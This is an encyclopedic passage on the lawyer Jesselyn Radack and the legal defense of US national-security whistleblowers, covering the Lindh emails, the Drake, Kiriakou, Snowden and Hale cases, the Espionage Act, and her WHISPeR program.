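# Jesselyn Radack and organized legal defense for national-security whistleblowers

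## Radack's own case and the law on disclosing secrets, to 2008

Jesselyn Radack is an American lawyer who left the Justice Department in 2002 after a dispute over a terrorism suspect. She has since helped defend people accused of disclosing government secrets, including Thomas Drake, Edward Snowden and Daniel Hale. Her work matters because American criminal law gives them almost no room to argue that they acted for the public good, and because the groups that now support insiders at AI companies have few other precedents to learn from.

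### What a prosecutor must prove

The Espionage Act, a 1917 US law, makes it a crime to keep or pass on national defense information without authority. Prosecutors who charge a journalist's source under it need not allege spying. They rely on section 793, mostly paragraph (d), for people who had lawful access to the material, and paragraph (e), for people who did not. Under either paragraph, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant had a document or information "relating to the national defense" and willfully gave it to someone not entitled to receive it, or willfully kept it and failed to return it. If the charge concerns information rather than a physical document, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

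Courts have read "national defense" information in the Espionage Act to mean closely held information whose release could do damage. The Act is older than the modern classification system, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the information was classified, though a classification stamp is usually a large part of their evidence. A defendant acts "willfully" if they knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they wished no one harm.

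Judges generally keep the reason for a leak from the jury because it does not bear on any element of the offense. For the same reason, US courts do not allow a public-interest defense, in which the defendant argues that the disclosure did the public more good than harm. An official who leaks proof of a crime commits the same offense as one who leaks out of vanity, and the difference can matter only when prosecutors decide whom to charge or when a judge passes sentence.

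Radack has said that the prosecution of Drake tested a novel theory that the Espionage Act could be used against leakers. The Federation of American Scientists disagreed in a review of her memoir, pointing out that prosecutors had already used the Act in the 1980s to convict Samuel Morison, who gave classified intelligence imagery to the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly*.

### What the whistleblower laws cover

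A whistleblower is a person inside an organization who discloses what they believe is wrongdoing or danger there. Whistleblower laws bar employers from retaliating for certain disclosures, called protected disclosures. Whether a disclosure is protected usually depends on its content and who receives it. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 prohibits federal agencies from punishing employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to public health or safety.

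Protected disclosures can be made to a reporter. The law professor James Moliterno noted in *Politically Motivated Bar Discipline* (2005) that the courts protected disclosures to the press but not complaints within the employee's own chain of command. Congress extended protection to those complaints in 2012. Disclosures to the press are not protected if the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. In those cases, an employee is protected only when disclosing it to an inspector general or another designated official. The Act also does not cover the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI or the other intelligence agencies.

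In 1998 Congress passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act. Despite its title, the act contains no remedy for retaliation. It sets out a procedure for reporting an "urgent concern" to Congress. An employee or contractor first takes the concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the employee may approach the committees directly, but only after giving notice and following the agency head's directions on how to do it.

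President Obama supplied part of the missing remedy in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19. It bars reprisals, including the loss of a security clearance, against intelligence employees who use official channels such as a supervisor, an inspector general or an intelligence committee. The directive gave nobody a right to sue and left most contractors uncovered until Congress extended protection to them in 2018. It does not protect people who go to the press. None of these measures is a defense to a criminal charge.

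### The Lindh emails

Radack's dispute fell under the 1989 Act. She had joined the Justice Department in 1995, and by 2001 she was a legal adviser in its Professional Responsibility Advisory Office, which answers ethics questions from the department's lawyers. On December 7, 2001, she was the attorney on duty when John DePue, a lawyer in the terrorism section, asked whether the FBI could interview John Walker Lindh, an American in US custody in Afghanistan who had been fighting alongside the Taliban. Lindh's father had hired a lawyer for him. The ethics rule at issue bars lawyers, and agents working for them, from questioning a person about a matter in which that person already has counsel. After consulting a senior colleague, Radack advised against the interview, replying that openly questioning a man in custody before his indictment was "not authorized by law". As an alternative, she suggested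 that the agent tell Lindh about the lawyer and ask whether Lindh wanted him (Boutilier 2004, *The Woman Who Knew Too Much*).

The FBI questioned Lindh over the weekend without telling him. When Radack found out on Monday, December 10, she wrote that the department might have to seal the interview or use it only for national security purposes, but said she did not yet have enough information to recommend this. On December 20 her supervisor, Claudia Flynn, told her that the office's involvement was over. On January 15, 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced charges against Lindh and told reporters that, to the department's knowledge, Lindh had not chosen a lawyer.

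On February 4 Flynn gave Radack a harsh performance review and told her that it would go into her personnel file unless she found another job. According to the review, she needed too much supervision and had given advice prematurely. It covered a period that ended in September 2001, before anyone had asked about Lindh, so the department could say that its complaints predated the dispute. But Radack had earned a performance bonus in 2000, and the review was unsigned and came outside the normal season. These facts, along with the offer to keep the review out of her file if she left, suggest that it was a way to get rid of an employee who had become inconvenient.

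Radack was still in the office on March 7 when Randy Bellows, the lead prosecutor, emailed to make sure he had everything she had written about the interrogation. He had two of her emails. She learned from him that the judge had ordered the department to produce its internal correspondence on the subject. Her part of that correspondence came to a dozen or more messages, but she found only three in the paper file. A colleague who looked at the file told her it had been "purged". With a technician's help, she recovered fourteen emails from her computer's archive and gave copies to Flynn with a memo. According to Radack, Flynn turned down her offer to send them to Bellows and said she would deal with it herself.

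Radack resigned on April 5 and joined a private law firm, Hawkins, Delafield & Wood. In June she heard a National Public Radio report that the department had never taken the position that Lindh was entitled to a lawyer during questioning. She concluded that her emails could not have reached the court, because she did not believe the department would publicly contradict its own filings. She gave the emails to Michael Isikoff of *Newsweek*, which put them online on June 15, 2002.

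A month later, just before a hearing on whether to exclude his statements to the FBI, Lindh pleaded guilty to two charges in exchange for a 20-year sentence. Prosecutors dropped nine others, including conspiracy to murder Americans. Radack and some of her supporters think the emails helped bring about the plea deal, but the evidence for that is weak. Lindh's lawyers said prosecutors first approached them around the start of June, before *Newsweek* had published anything, and their motion to exclude the statements did not use Radack's argument that Lindh already had a lawyer.

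### The investigation and the bar referrals

On June 19 the judge in the Lindh case asked the department whether anyone bound by his orders had leaked the emails, and the department's inspector general began looking for the source. Eighteen employees had received the messages, and according to Boutilier only Radack refused to swear that she had not disclosed them. Investigators then went to her new firm. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the firm searched its records and found calls and faxes to Isikoff from her phone. The firm told her to sign an affidavit denying the leak or resign. She did neither, and it put her on paid leave on October 25, 2002, and on unpaid leave a month later. It then unsuccessfully contested her unemployment claim of $309 a week. According to Mother Jones' *Anatomy of a Whistleblower*, the firm explained in its letter that it represented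 only governmental entities.

Radack had told the firm that the Whistleblower Protection Act covered her because she had raised the missing emails with her superiors. This argument was weak. The Act binds federal agencies, not law firms, and according to Moliterno's account of the case law, courts did not protect complaints to one's own superiors. Her disclosure to *Newsweek* had a stronger claim to protection, but she did not admit to it until a court filing of December 31, 2003.

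In January 2003 the inspector general referred Radack for possible prosecution. Nobody told her what the charge might be. The emails were not classified, so section 793 did not fit well, and Mother Jones guessed that the charge would be theft of government property. The judge in the Lindh case had already concluded that her disclosure did "not technically" violate any of his orders. On September 11, 2003 the Justice Department told her lawyers that it had closed the investigation without charges.

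Seven weeks later, on October 31, the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility told the bar authorities in Maryland and the District of Columbia, where Radack was licensed, that she "may have violated" her duty not to reveal privileged information. Maryland dismissed the referral on February 23, 2005, but the District's stayed open until 2011. A lawyer has to explain an open referral to every prospective employer, as she would an open criminal investigation. By early 2004, Radack had had only one formal interview since the criminal case closed.

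Radack's own defense came from several sources. Rick Robinson of the firm Fulbright & Jaworski represented her in the leak investigation, Mona Lyons handled the employment side, and Bruce Fein, a Justice Department official under President Reagan, joined without charge. The Government Accountability Project (GAP), a Washington nonprofit that defends whistleblowers, advised her. Radack put the cost at $30,000 and started a fund to cover it.

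### *Radack v. Department of Justice*

In 2004 Radack sued the department over the referral letters. On August 9, 2005, in *Radack v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Henry Kennedy rejected her claim that the letters breached the Privacy Act, which restricts what agencies may do with personal records. The department had published a notice that it might send such records to state bars, and Kennedy accepted its view that the notice covered former employees. He let her other claim go forward without deciding whether she was right. She argued that the department's policy required it to conclude that a lawyer had committed misconduct before telling a bar, whereas the letters alleged only that she might have.

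The passage with the most bearing on Radack's reputation is Judge Kennedy's statement, in his account of the facts, that she "was mistaken" in believing that her emails had never reached the Lindh court. On March 1 and March 11, 2002, Bellows had filed 33 documents connected with the ethics office, including her fourteen emails, under seal for the Lindh judge alone to read. Radack had no way of knowing this, but that judge had already had the emails for three months when she gave them to *Newsweek*.

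Some sympathetic accounts leave this out. Radack herself wrote on Daily Kos in 2007 that Jane Mayer of *The New Yorker* had confirmed her story. Mayer's article, "Lost in the Jihad", appeared in March 2003, two years before the ruling. It cited a list compiled by the prosecution as evidence that the department did not hand over the most critical email, which questioned whether Lindh's confession could be used, until after Radack had confronted Flynn.

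Mayer's report and the judge's finding can both be true. Boutilier noticed in the court docket that the government filed some of its documents only on March 11, four days after Radack recovered her emails, so Radack's memo may have prompted this second filing. The department maintained that the emails were in the first filing, and its spokeswoman told Mother Jones that the Lindh prosecutors, though apparently not Bellows, already had most of them before Radack complained. Because the documents are sealed, outsiders cannot determine which filing contained the emails. Even on the reading most favorable to Radack, the emails reached the court ten days late, perhaps after a failed attempt to conceal them. Her best reason for going to the press was her mistaken belief that the court never saw the evidence.

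Much of the rest of her account stands. The government did not contest that the office's file was incomplete, or that someone should have told her about the court order earlier. The Whistleblower Protection Act requires a belief to be reasonable, not correct, and Radack had some grounds for suspicion when she found three emails in a file where she had put a dozen. The review, the loss of her job at the firm and the referrals all happened as she described, although Kennedy did not rule on whether they amounted to retaliation.

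Radack did give the advice, and the FBI went ahead regardless, but whether the advice was correct is disputed. Michael Chertoff, then head of the department's criminal division, cited *Moran v. Burbine*, a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court held that police need not tell a suspect that a relative has hired a lawyer. He argued that the ethics rule bound attorneys, not FBI agents questioning a combatant overseas. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he also disputed whether one attorney's advice counted as an opinion of her office. Radack told Boutilier that the legal point could be debated "one way or another". Moliterno, who defends her, acknowledges that she may have misapplied the rule.

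### May a government lawyer disclose such advice?

A lawyer must ordinarily keep a client's confidences, and that duty seems clearly to cover advice given to a prosecutor. One difficulty is identifying the client. Doug Hartnett of GAP told Boutilier that Radack worked "for the taxpayers"; the American Bar Association's ethics counsel replied that courts had ruled both ways.

Radack's argument did not depend on that question. Moliterno explains that the District of Columbia's ethics rules let a private lawyer reveal a confidence when another law *requires* it, but let a government lawyer do so when another law merely *permits* it. Radack argued that the Whistleblower Protection Act permits disclosure because it protects employees who disclose illegality or abuse of authority, including to the press. The department answered that the Act might not apply to former employees, and that in any case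 it doesn't authorize disclosures but only stops an agency from taking certain personnel actions against people who have made them.

Moliterno reads the Act as covering former employees, and points out that a government could otherwise use bad references or a bar complaint to punish anyone who spoke up after leaving. The department's second argument, that a rule against firing someone for an act is not quite permission to do it, is harder to answer. Moliterno concedes that the Act places no explicit limit on what a bar association may do. He replies that Congress passed the Act to encourage such disclosures, and that the United States, as the client, has in effect waived confidentiality for them in advance. He argues that no agency head can take back a waiver that the client enacted as a statute.

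This argument is persuasive about the Act's purpose but less so about its wording. It is still tenable after the 2005 ruling, in which Kennedy did not decide the confidentiality question. Moliterno also argued that Radack was entitled to expose a fraud on the court, but that argument no longer holds, because he wrote before the ruling and assumed that the court had probably never received all of the emails.

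The bar referral against Radack was five years old and still unresolved in October 2008, when she asked in *A Recent Report Reveals Numerous Ethics Violations by Former Justice Department Attorneys* why no bar referrals had followed an official report on the political firing of nine US attorneys (Radack, 2008). She had served on the D.C. Bar's legal ethics committee while the referral was pending, and it was still pending when she went to work for the Government Accountability Project (GAP).

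## The Drake, Kiriakou and Snowden cases, 2008 to 2014

GAP had been defending whistleblowers since 1977. Its lawyers filed retaliation complaints, testified to Congress and campaigned for new laws, including the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. When Radack joined in 2008, she took on its national-security work, where clients soon faced prison as well as dismissal. In their late 2011 article *The Criminalization of Whistleblowing*, Radack and her GAP colleague Kathleen McClellan counted five Espionage Act cases under President Obama, more than under all earlier presidents combined.

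People facing such charges needed a criminal defense lawyer, and GAP did not take on that role. Two federal public defenders, James Wyda and Deborah Boardman, defended Thomas Drake, a senior executive at the National Security Agency (NSA), in court. GAP represented him for free on matters outside the criminal case, with Radack as his whistleblower counsel. Radack and McClellan (2011) explained in their *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Defendant* that GAP was "not part of Mr. Drake's criminal defense team" but had filed a reprisal complaint for him with the Defense Department's inspector general. Radack also argued his case to reporters, and Drake joined GAP on Capitol Hill to lobby for a stronger whistleblower law, according to Truthout's *Former NSA Official's Advice to Fellow Whistleblowers*.

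### Trailblazer and the FBI search

By the time Drake joined the NSA's staff in August 2001, its leaders had chosen Trailblazer, a new system to sift the growing volume of digital communications. The program, run largely by contractors, cost more than $1 billion and failed. Drake favored ThinThread, the system they had passed over, which had cost about $3 million to develop and had built-in protections for Americans' privacy.

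In September 2002, three retired NSA officials and Diane Roark, a former House Intelligence Committee staff member, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about the choice. Drake did not sign the complaint but became the main witness. According to GAP's brief, his supervisors told him to cooperate, and he gave the investigators at least 2,500 pages on paper and several hundred emails. He had also testified under subpoena to congressional inquiries into the September 11 attacks. The inspector general's December 2004 report supported the complaint but was secret, and the NSA released a heavily redacted version only in June 2011.

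By early 2006 Drake was writing to Siobhan Gorman, a *Baltimore Sun* reporter, under an alias and through an encrypted email service. Gorman published a series of articles on mismanagement at the NSA. Drake has always maintained that he gave her nothing classified.

An investigation into a different leak led the FBI to Drake. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA was wiretapping Americans without warrants, and the Justice Department began a large investigation to find the sources. Agents searched the homes of the four complainants in July 2007 and Drake's on November 28. GAP's brief alleged that the inspector general's office had given their names to the Justice Department, violating its duty to keep witnesses' identities confidential. John Crane, who had run the Defense Department's whistleblower unit, later made the same allegation about Drake. Prosecutors never charged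 Drake with leaking to the *Times*.

Drake at first cooperated without a lawyer, and his three interviews with the FBI lasted about 19 hours. Four of the ten charges he later faced were for lying to FBI agents. He then paid a private attorney more than $82,000 over the two years of the investigation and took out a second mortgage to help cover it, according to *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* (Wyda and Boardman, 2011). GAP helped him for free, but he still had to pay for a criminal lawyer until he qualified for a public defender.

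### The indictment

Prosecutors had drafted an indictment accusing Drake of disclosing secrets to a reporter. A new prosecutor, William Welch, dropped that theory and charged him with keeping documents at home. On April 14, 2010, the grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts: five of willfully retaining national defense information under section 793(e), one of obstruction of justice and four of making false statements.

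GAP and much of the press said that Drake faced 35 years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Senior Executive Charged with Illegally Retaining Classified Information, Obstructing Justice* (2010) listed maximum sentences of 10 years for each retention count, 20 for obstruction and 5 for each false statement. The 35-year figure therefore counts each type of offense once. The maximums for all ten counts, served consecutively, would total 90 years. Federal judges usually sentence first offenders to far less than the maximum, so neither figure was a realistic forecast.

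The retention counts were based on five documents. One, "Regular Meetings", was a schedule marked "unclassified". Another was an email headed "What a Success", which the NSA had circulated widely and declassified after the indictment. J. William Leonard, a defense expert who had overseen the classification system under President George W. Bush, said the email should never have been secret. The defense said Drake had taken the other three home by mistake, among thousands of unclassified papers related to the inspector general's inquiry.

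At the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Motions Hearing* (2011), Welch responded that Drake had altered the markings on four of the documents to get them out of the building, signed five secrecy agreements and admitted in his interviews that the subject matter was classified. These claims never went before a jury.

### What the judge made of the whistleblower argument

Two days before that hearing, on March 29, 2011, GAP had asked to file a brief as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers the court legal argument. The brief argued that the First Amendment protected Drake's contact with the press and that the Inspector General Act protected him as a witness. Judge Richard Bennett accepted the brief but told Radack in court that it was "of limited utility". He thought the First Amendment had little bearing on the charges: "this is not a disclosure case; this is a retention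 case."

Bennett also barred the defense from arguing that whistleblowing justified Drake's conduct. Wyda had never planned to argue this. The public defenders' case was that Drake had made a mistake. Because the prosecution had to prove that Drake acted willfully, Bennett ruled that the defense could tell the jury he had cooperated with the inspector general, as evidence of his intent.

The exchange illustrates a risk in having two sets of lawyers. A public campaign that presents the client as having knowingly taken a stand can undercut the defense at trial, which may depend on the client not having known that a document was secret. Radack and McClellan guarded against this by stating in their brief that its arguments did not conflict with a defense of inadvertence and that they were not claiming a right to keep classified documents.

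### The fight over classified exhibits

The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980 governs how secrets may come into a criminal trial. Congress wanted to stop "graymail", in which defendants threaten to expose secrets so that the government will drop the case. Bennett set out the steps in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011):

1. Before trial, the defendant must give notice of the classified information he expects to disclose.
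2. The judge decides which of it is relevant and admissible.
3. Prosecutors may offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the facts that the secret would tend to prove. The judge allows it only if it leaves the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
4. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge may then strike testimony, decide the issue against the government, dismiss some of the counts or, as a last resort, dismiss the whole indictment.

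After a ruling against them, prosecutors must either let the secret into open court or give up evidence and perhaps the case. They face the same choice with their own exhibits, because to prove that someone kept a secret document, they have to show the jury enough of it to support the charge.

Wyda and Boardman gave their notice on April 8, 2011, and Bennett began his review on April 26. Prosecutors also asked to redact unclassified material, relying on a 1959 law that lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. No court had applied that law as a privilege in a criminal case, but on June 2 Bennett let prosecutors use it that way. However, he ruled that some of the material had no adequate substitute.

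On June 5 prosecutors said they would remove every reference to a particular NSA technology from their exhibits. Drake signed a plea agreement on June 9, days before the trial was due to begin. The Federation of American Scientists' collection of the case files, *USA v. Thomas A. Drake*, lists a further sealed order on substitutions issued between those dates.

### The plea and the sentence

Drake pleaded guilty on June 10 to exceeding his authorized use of a government computer, a misdemeanor that was not in the indictment. In return, prosecutors moved to dismiss all ten felony counts. He admitted taking information from the NSA's network to give to someone who had no authority to receive it. His lawyers stressed that the offense did not involve mishandling classified information.

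At the sentencing on July 15, Welch asked for a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other officials. He wanted at least $10,000, to cancel out the Ridenhour Prize for truth-telling that Drake had received in April. Bennett refused to impose any fine and sentenced Drake to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service.

Judge Bennett was harsher on the government. *Handling of Drake Leak Case was "Unconscionable," Court Said* (Aftergood, 2011) reports that he called it "unconscionable" that Drake had waited about two and a half years after the search to learn whether he would be charged, and that prosecutors then dropped the case on the eve of trial. "That's four years of hell that a citizen goes through," he said. Welch could not explain the delay. Bennett criticized how the government had handled the case but did not find that it had prosecuted Drake in reprisal for his complaints.

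Drake stayed out of prison but did not get his career back. He had lost his clearance the day after the search and resigned from the NSA in 2008, five years short of a federal pension. Strayer University dismissed him from a teaching job days after the indictment. By his sentencing, he was working in an Apple store.

### Why the case collapsed

Prosecutors blamed the CIPA rulings. According to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Senior Executive Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of Government Computer* (2011), the rulings would have put highly classified information into public exhibits without substitution, and the NSA thought this would harm national security.

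Radack said it was a myth that the case was too classified to try. She told reporters that Welch had opened plea talks about a week before the deal, at the urging of Lanny Breuer, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. She partly credited sympathetic coverage, including a *60 Minutes* broadcast on May 22 and Jane Mayer's article "The Secret Sharer" in *The New Yorker* of May 23. The national-security blog emptywheel pointed out that, by Radack's timeline, the talks began around the day Bennett ruled on the substitutions.

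The court filings support the department's account blaming secrecy, although the department had an interest in giving that account because the alternative was to admit that it had brought a weak case. Bennett rejected some substitutes, and prosecutors then gave up evidence they had spent a year preparing to use. The loss was worse because the evidence was already weak, with two of the five charged documents barely secret.

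The coverage came at the right time to influence Breuer and may explain why such a senior official intervened. It cannot explain the rulings, which followed weeks of argument over individual documents. The prosecution probably collapsed mainly because of the public defenders' work and Drake's refusal of earlier plea offers, without which the case would never have come so close to trial. GAP's support may have helped him hold out. Bennett told Drake that no two lawyers in the country could have done better for him than Wyda and Boardman.

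### John Kiriakou

John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, had similar support but still went to prison. In a 2007 television interview, he became the first CIA officer to confirm publicly that the agency had waterboarded a prisoner. In 2012, prosecutors charged him with five offenses, three under the Espionage Act, mainly for giving journalists information about two CIA colleagues. Experienced criminal lawyers, including Plato Cacheris and Robert Trout, defended him in court, while Radack argued publicly that the government was punishing him for exposing torture.

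In October 2012 Kiriakou pleaded guilty to one count of revealing a covert officer's identity, under the Intelligence Identities Protection Act of 1982, and prosecutors dropped the other four counts. In January 2013 Judge Leonie Brinkema sentenced him to 30 months, the term fixed in the plea agreement, and said she would have given him more time if she could. She rejected the description of him as a whistleblower.

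Kiriakou's case differed from Drake's mostly in the evidence. Kiriakou had emailed a covert officer's name to a reporter, and nobody could argue that the name should never have been secret. His lawyers had less to bargain with under CIPA, because prosecutors could prove the charge while calling the officer "Covert Officer A". Shortly before the plea, Brinkema also ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove any intent to harm the United States. The name exposed no wrongdoing, so the argument about torture, however strong, did not rebut the charge to which he pleaded guilty.

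### Edward Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of documents on the agency's surveillance programs. Prosecutors charged him that month with theft of government property and two offenses under the Espionage Act. He was in Hong Kong by then and flew on to Moscow, where Russia granted him temporary asylum on August 1.

Radack was one of several lawyers who helped Snowden, but she did not lead his defense. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union was his main legal adviser. Cacheris, who had defended Kiriakou, discussed a possible plea with American prosecutors. Anatoly Kucherena handled the asylum claim in Russia, and Robert Tibbo had advised Snowden in Hong Kong.

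On September 30, 2013, Radack read a statement from Snowden to a committee of the European Parliament. On October 9, she and Drake met him in Moscow with Ray McGovern, a former CIA analyst, and Coleen Rowley, a former FBI agent. They gave him the Sam Adams Award, a prize for integrity in intelligence work that Radack and Drake had received in 2011. Back in the United States, Radack described his situation to reporters and defended his decision to go to the press.

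American lawyers could advise Snowden, carry messages and explore a deal, but they could not offer him safe passage because the State Department had revoked his passport. They were also unlikely to be able to contest the charges while he stayed out of the court's reach. His safety depended on Russia's willingness to let him stay. In January 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder said he would talk to Snowden's lawyers if Snowden accepted responsibility, but ruled out clemency. The two sides reached no agreement.

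### The dispute over the word "whistleblower"

Officials objected to the word "whistleblower" partly because Congress had provided other ways to report concerns. At Drake's hearing, Welch argued that employees could take classified concerns to an inspector general or directly to the intelligence committees, and that courts could not create an exception for every "disgruntled employee". He overstated this access when he told Bennett that employees could approach the committees without notifying their employer. The 1998 whistleblower act requires notice to the head of the agency.

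A second objection was that people with clearances had promised to keep secrets and could not judge alone what was safe to release. Breuer made this point after Drake's plea. David Petraeus, then CIA director, made a similar point after Kiriakou's plea when he told his staff that oaths matter.

Radack and McClellan replied in their article that these defendants were whistleblowers because of what they had disclosed and, in some cases, why. They used the definition in the Whistleblower Protection Act, and so included even defendants who had never called themselves whistleblowers, such as Stephen Kim, a State Department adviser accused of leaking intelligence about North Korea's nuclear plans.

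This argument uses the statute's definition but omits its limits. The statute does not protect classified disclosures to the press, and it excludes the CIA and the NSA. In Kim's case, Radack and McClellan relied on the public's interest in North Korea's intentions, which is not evidence of wrongdoing by anyone in the US government. Their definition is defensible as a moral claim but too broad as a statement of the law.

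Drake fits the definition best. He took his concerns to official investigators, who largely agreed with him in their report, and prosecutors never charged him with disclosing secrets to anyone. Kiriakou exposed torture, but he also revealed a colleague's name. Snowden revealed a phone-records program that a federal appeals court held unlawful in 2015. He also revealed much about foreign intelligence that had no obvious connection to wrongdoing. Officials said they had found no record of a formal complaint from him. Snowden answered that he had raised his concerns with colleagues and that Drake's treatment had shown him what to expect from official channels.

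## WHISPeR and the dispute over how to help whistleblowers, 2015 to 2026

Radack left GAP and in 2015 founded the Whistleblower and Source Protection Program (WHISPeR), which gives free legal representation to whistleblowers and journalists' sources. It belongs to ExposeFacts, a journalistic nonprofit that the Institute for Public Accuracy launched in June 2014 to encourage whistleblowers to come forward. WHISPeR describes itself as the first project of a journalistic nonprofit to offer sources legal representation. This arrangement creates a potential conflict of interest, because a publisher wants the disclosure and a lawyer may have to advise against it. ExposeFacts separated the two roles at first contact. In 2021 it told readers in its *News and Commentary* that the journalists who reviewed submissions were not attorneys and would forward requests for legal help to WHISPeR, which might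 not take the case.

The Institute is also WHISPeR's fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives tax-deductible donations on behalf of a smaller project. Foundation grants and individual donors fund WHISPeR, according to *Whisper*, a profile by AIWI, a group that directs insiders at AI companies to legal help. WHISPeR's budget is hard to determine because a sponsored project normally files no separate tax return and its spending is included in the sponsor's totals.

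WHISPeR lists only two staff members, Radack and William Neuheisel, who organizes campaigns for clients and works on legislative reform. AIWI also lists Kathleen McClellan, Radack's colleague from GAP, as deputy director.

### From first contact to aftercare

People can contact WHISPeR anonymously. According to AIWI, the right time to do so is before making a protected disclosure, after an employer has retaliated, or when a journalist suggests talking to a lawyer. WHISPeR considers itself a poor fit for environmental, discrimination and purely corporate cases.

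A client who has not yet disclosed anything needs to know what they may lawfully say, and to whom. WHISPeR can consult outside experts on classification and technology when advising them. If the employer has already retaliated, Radack can bring a complaint before an administrative body or a federal court. She is licensed in Maryland and the District of Columbia, and may need a local lawyer to join her in cases elsewhere.

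WHISPeR also manages clients' contact with the press and runs free workshops that teach journalists how to protect sources. It offers some support after a case ends and refers clients elsewhere for counseling.

WHISPeR represents people whom the government suspects of disclosing classified information, but it neither solicits nor accepts such information. A lawyer without a clearance is not entitled to receive it, so a client who hands over a secret document risks a further charge under the Espionage Act, and a lawyer who keeps the document may risk one too. A lawyer can still advise a suspect without holding the documents. If the case goes to court, defense lawyers with clearances can read them under the court's rules.

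Those rules make the work slow and expensive. In *Challenges in Defending National Security Whistleblowers*, Radack explains that waiting for clearances can lengthen a client's detention and raise costs. Lawyers may have to meet the client in a secure room without electronic devices, sometimes without taking notes, and leave their work in secure storage.

### The drone clients

WHISPeR names five early clients who had worked on the US drone program. Brandon Bryant operated sensors on Predator drones, and Lisa Ling was a technician in an Air National Guard unit that helped maintain the military's intelligence network. Christopher Aaron analyzed intelligence for the CIA and the Defense Department. Cian Westmoreland helped build a signal relay station at Kandahar in Afghanistan. The fifth, Daniel Hale, went to prison. AIWI adds about a dozen pilots and technicians who have remained anonymous.

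In November 2015 Bryant, Westmoreland and two other veterans told reporters that drone strikes were helping the Islamic State recruit. Ling and Hale appeared in *National Bird*, a 2016 documentary about the drone program, and Aaron told his story to *The New York Times Magazine* in 2018.

Some of their evidence needs careful handling. According to WHISPeR, a report given to Westmoreland after his tour credited him with assisting in more than 200 enemy kills, and the United Nations found that this number included 359 civilians. It could not have; 359 was the UN's count of civilians killed by airstrikes across Afghanistan in 2009.

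All five had criticized the same program in public, but prosecutors charged only Hale, whom they accused of giving a reporter secret documents. The others talked about their own work and what it had done to them. Legal advice may have helped them stay within the law, though nobody can know whether prosecutors would otherwise have charged them.

### Daniel Hale

Hale served in the Air Force from 2009 to 2013, including at Bagram Air Base in Afghanistan, where he helped select targets. He then worked for a defense contractor and had access to secret documents on targeted killing. In October 2015 *The Intercept*, an online news outlet, published a series based on such documents. The documents showed that the government was undercounting civilian deaths. Hale had already been under investigation for about a year.

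A grand jury first indicted Hale on March 7, 2019, and prosecutors announced a revised indictment on May 9. It had five counts, four under espionage laws and one for theft of government property. The Intercept's *statement on the indictment of alleged drone strike whistleblower* (2019) gave the maximum sentence as 50 years, which, like the 35 years quoted for Drake, was not a forecast of the actual sentence. The statement did not confirm that Hale was The Intercept's source.

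Federal public defenders, including Todd Richman and Cadence Mertz, represented Hale in court. On September 16, 2019, they filed two motions to dismiss. They argued in one that using the Espionage Act against a journalist's source violated the First Amendment, and alleged in the other that the government had singled Hale out and was prosecuting him vindictively. The Federation of American Scientists has collected both motions with the other filings in the case.

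Judge Liam O'Grady rejected the First Amendment challenge. He also granted the prosecutors' request to keep evidence of Hale's motive out of the trial, according to *Former intelligence contractor, charged under Espionage Act, changes plea to guilty*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

On March 31, 2021, about a week before his trial, Hale pleaded guilty to one count of retaining and transmitting national defense information. The Dissenter's *Drone Whistleblower Charged With Violating Espionage Act Pleads Guilty* reported that prosecutors kept the other four counts open. Drake's plea, by contrast, had ended every felony charge against him.

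Before sentencing, Hale's lawyers asked for any official assessment of the damage he had caused, but O'Grady refused. According to The Dissenter's *Judge Reduces Burden On Prosecutors In Espionage Act Case Against Drone Whistleblower*, prosecutors had said they did not intend to argue that actual harm resulted. On July 27, 2021, O'Grady sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison. That was longer than Kiriakou's 30 months but shorter than the 63 months that Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, received in 2018 for leaking a report on Russian hacking.

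WHISPeR worked outside the courtroom. After Hale's plea, Radack said in a statement quoted by WSWS (2021), a socialist news site, that he was "not a spy" and that the government had accused him of giving a journalist truthful information of public interest. Neuheisel organized a support campaign. Supporters asked President Biden for clemency, which he did not grant.

Hale was in jail by early May 2021, awaiting sentencing. By October he was in a Communications Management Unit, a prison unit that closely monitors and restricts inmates' calls, letters and visits. The government had set up these units mainly for terrorism cases. He left prison in 2024. That October, according to WHISPeR's *In the News*, he became the first winner of an award named after Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971.

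WHISPeR's campaign kept attention on Hale and what he disclosed. There is no evidence that it shortened his sentence, and it had little chance of affecting the verdict after O'Grady excluded evidence of Hale's motive.

### Do internal channels work?

O'Grady told Hale that he could have been a whistleblower without taking documents to the press. Another judge had told Terry Albury, an FBI agent who received 48 months for leaking, that he "had other options". Radack and McClellan replied in *The Myth of “Internal Channels” for National Security Whistleblowers*, published in September 2021, that those options often fail. They objected mainly to who runs the internal channels, because an inspector general belongs to the same agency, or at least the same branch of government, as the people accused. Most intelligence employees cannot take a retaliation claim to an outside court.

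They support this with their own clients and other cases:

- Robin Marcato worked in the inspector general's office of the US Agency for International Development. She reported internally, was fired and lost her retaliation case four years later.
- John Parkinson told his superiors that FBI pilots were using government aircraft to visit prostitutes. The FBI fired him. He won his case after seven years, but the FBI then revoked his clearance and he retired.
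- Robert MacLean, an air marshal, won at the Supreme Court after almost nine years. His agency reinstated him and then fired him again.
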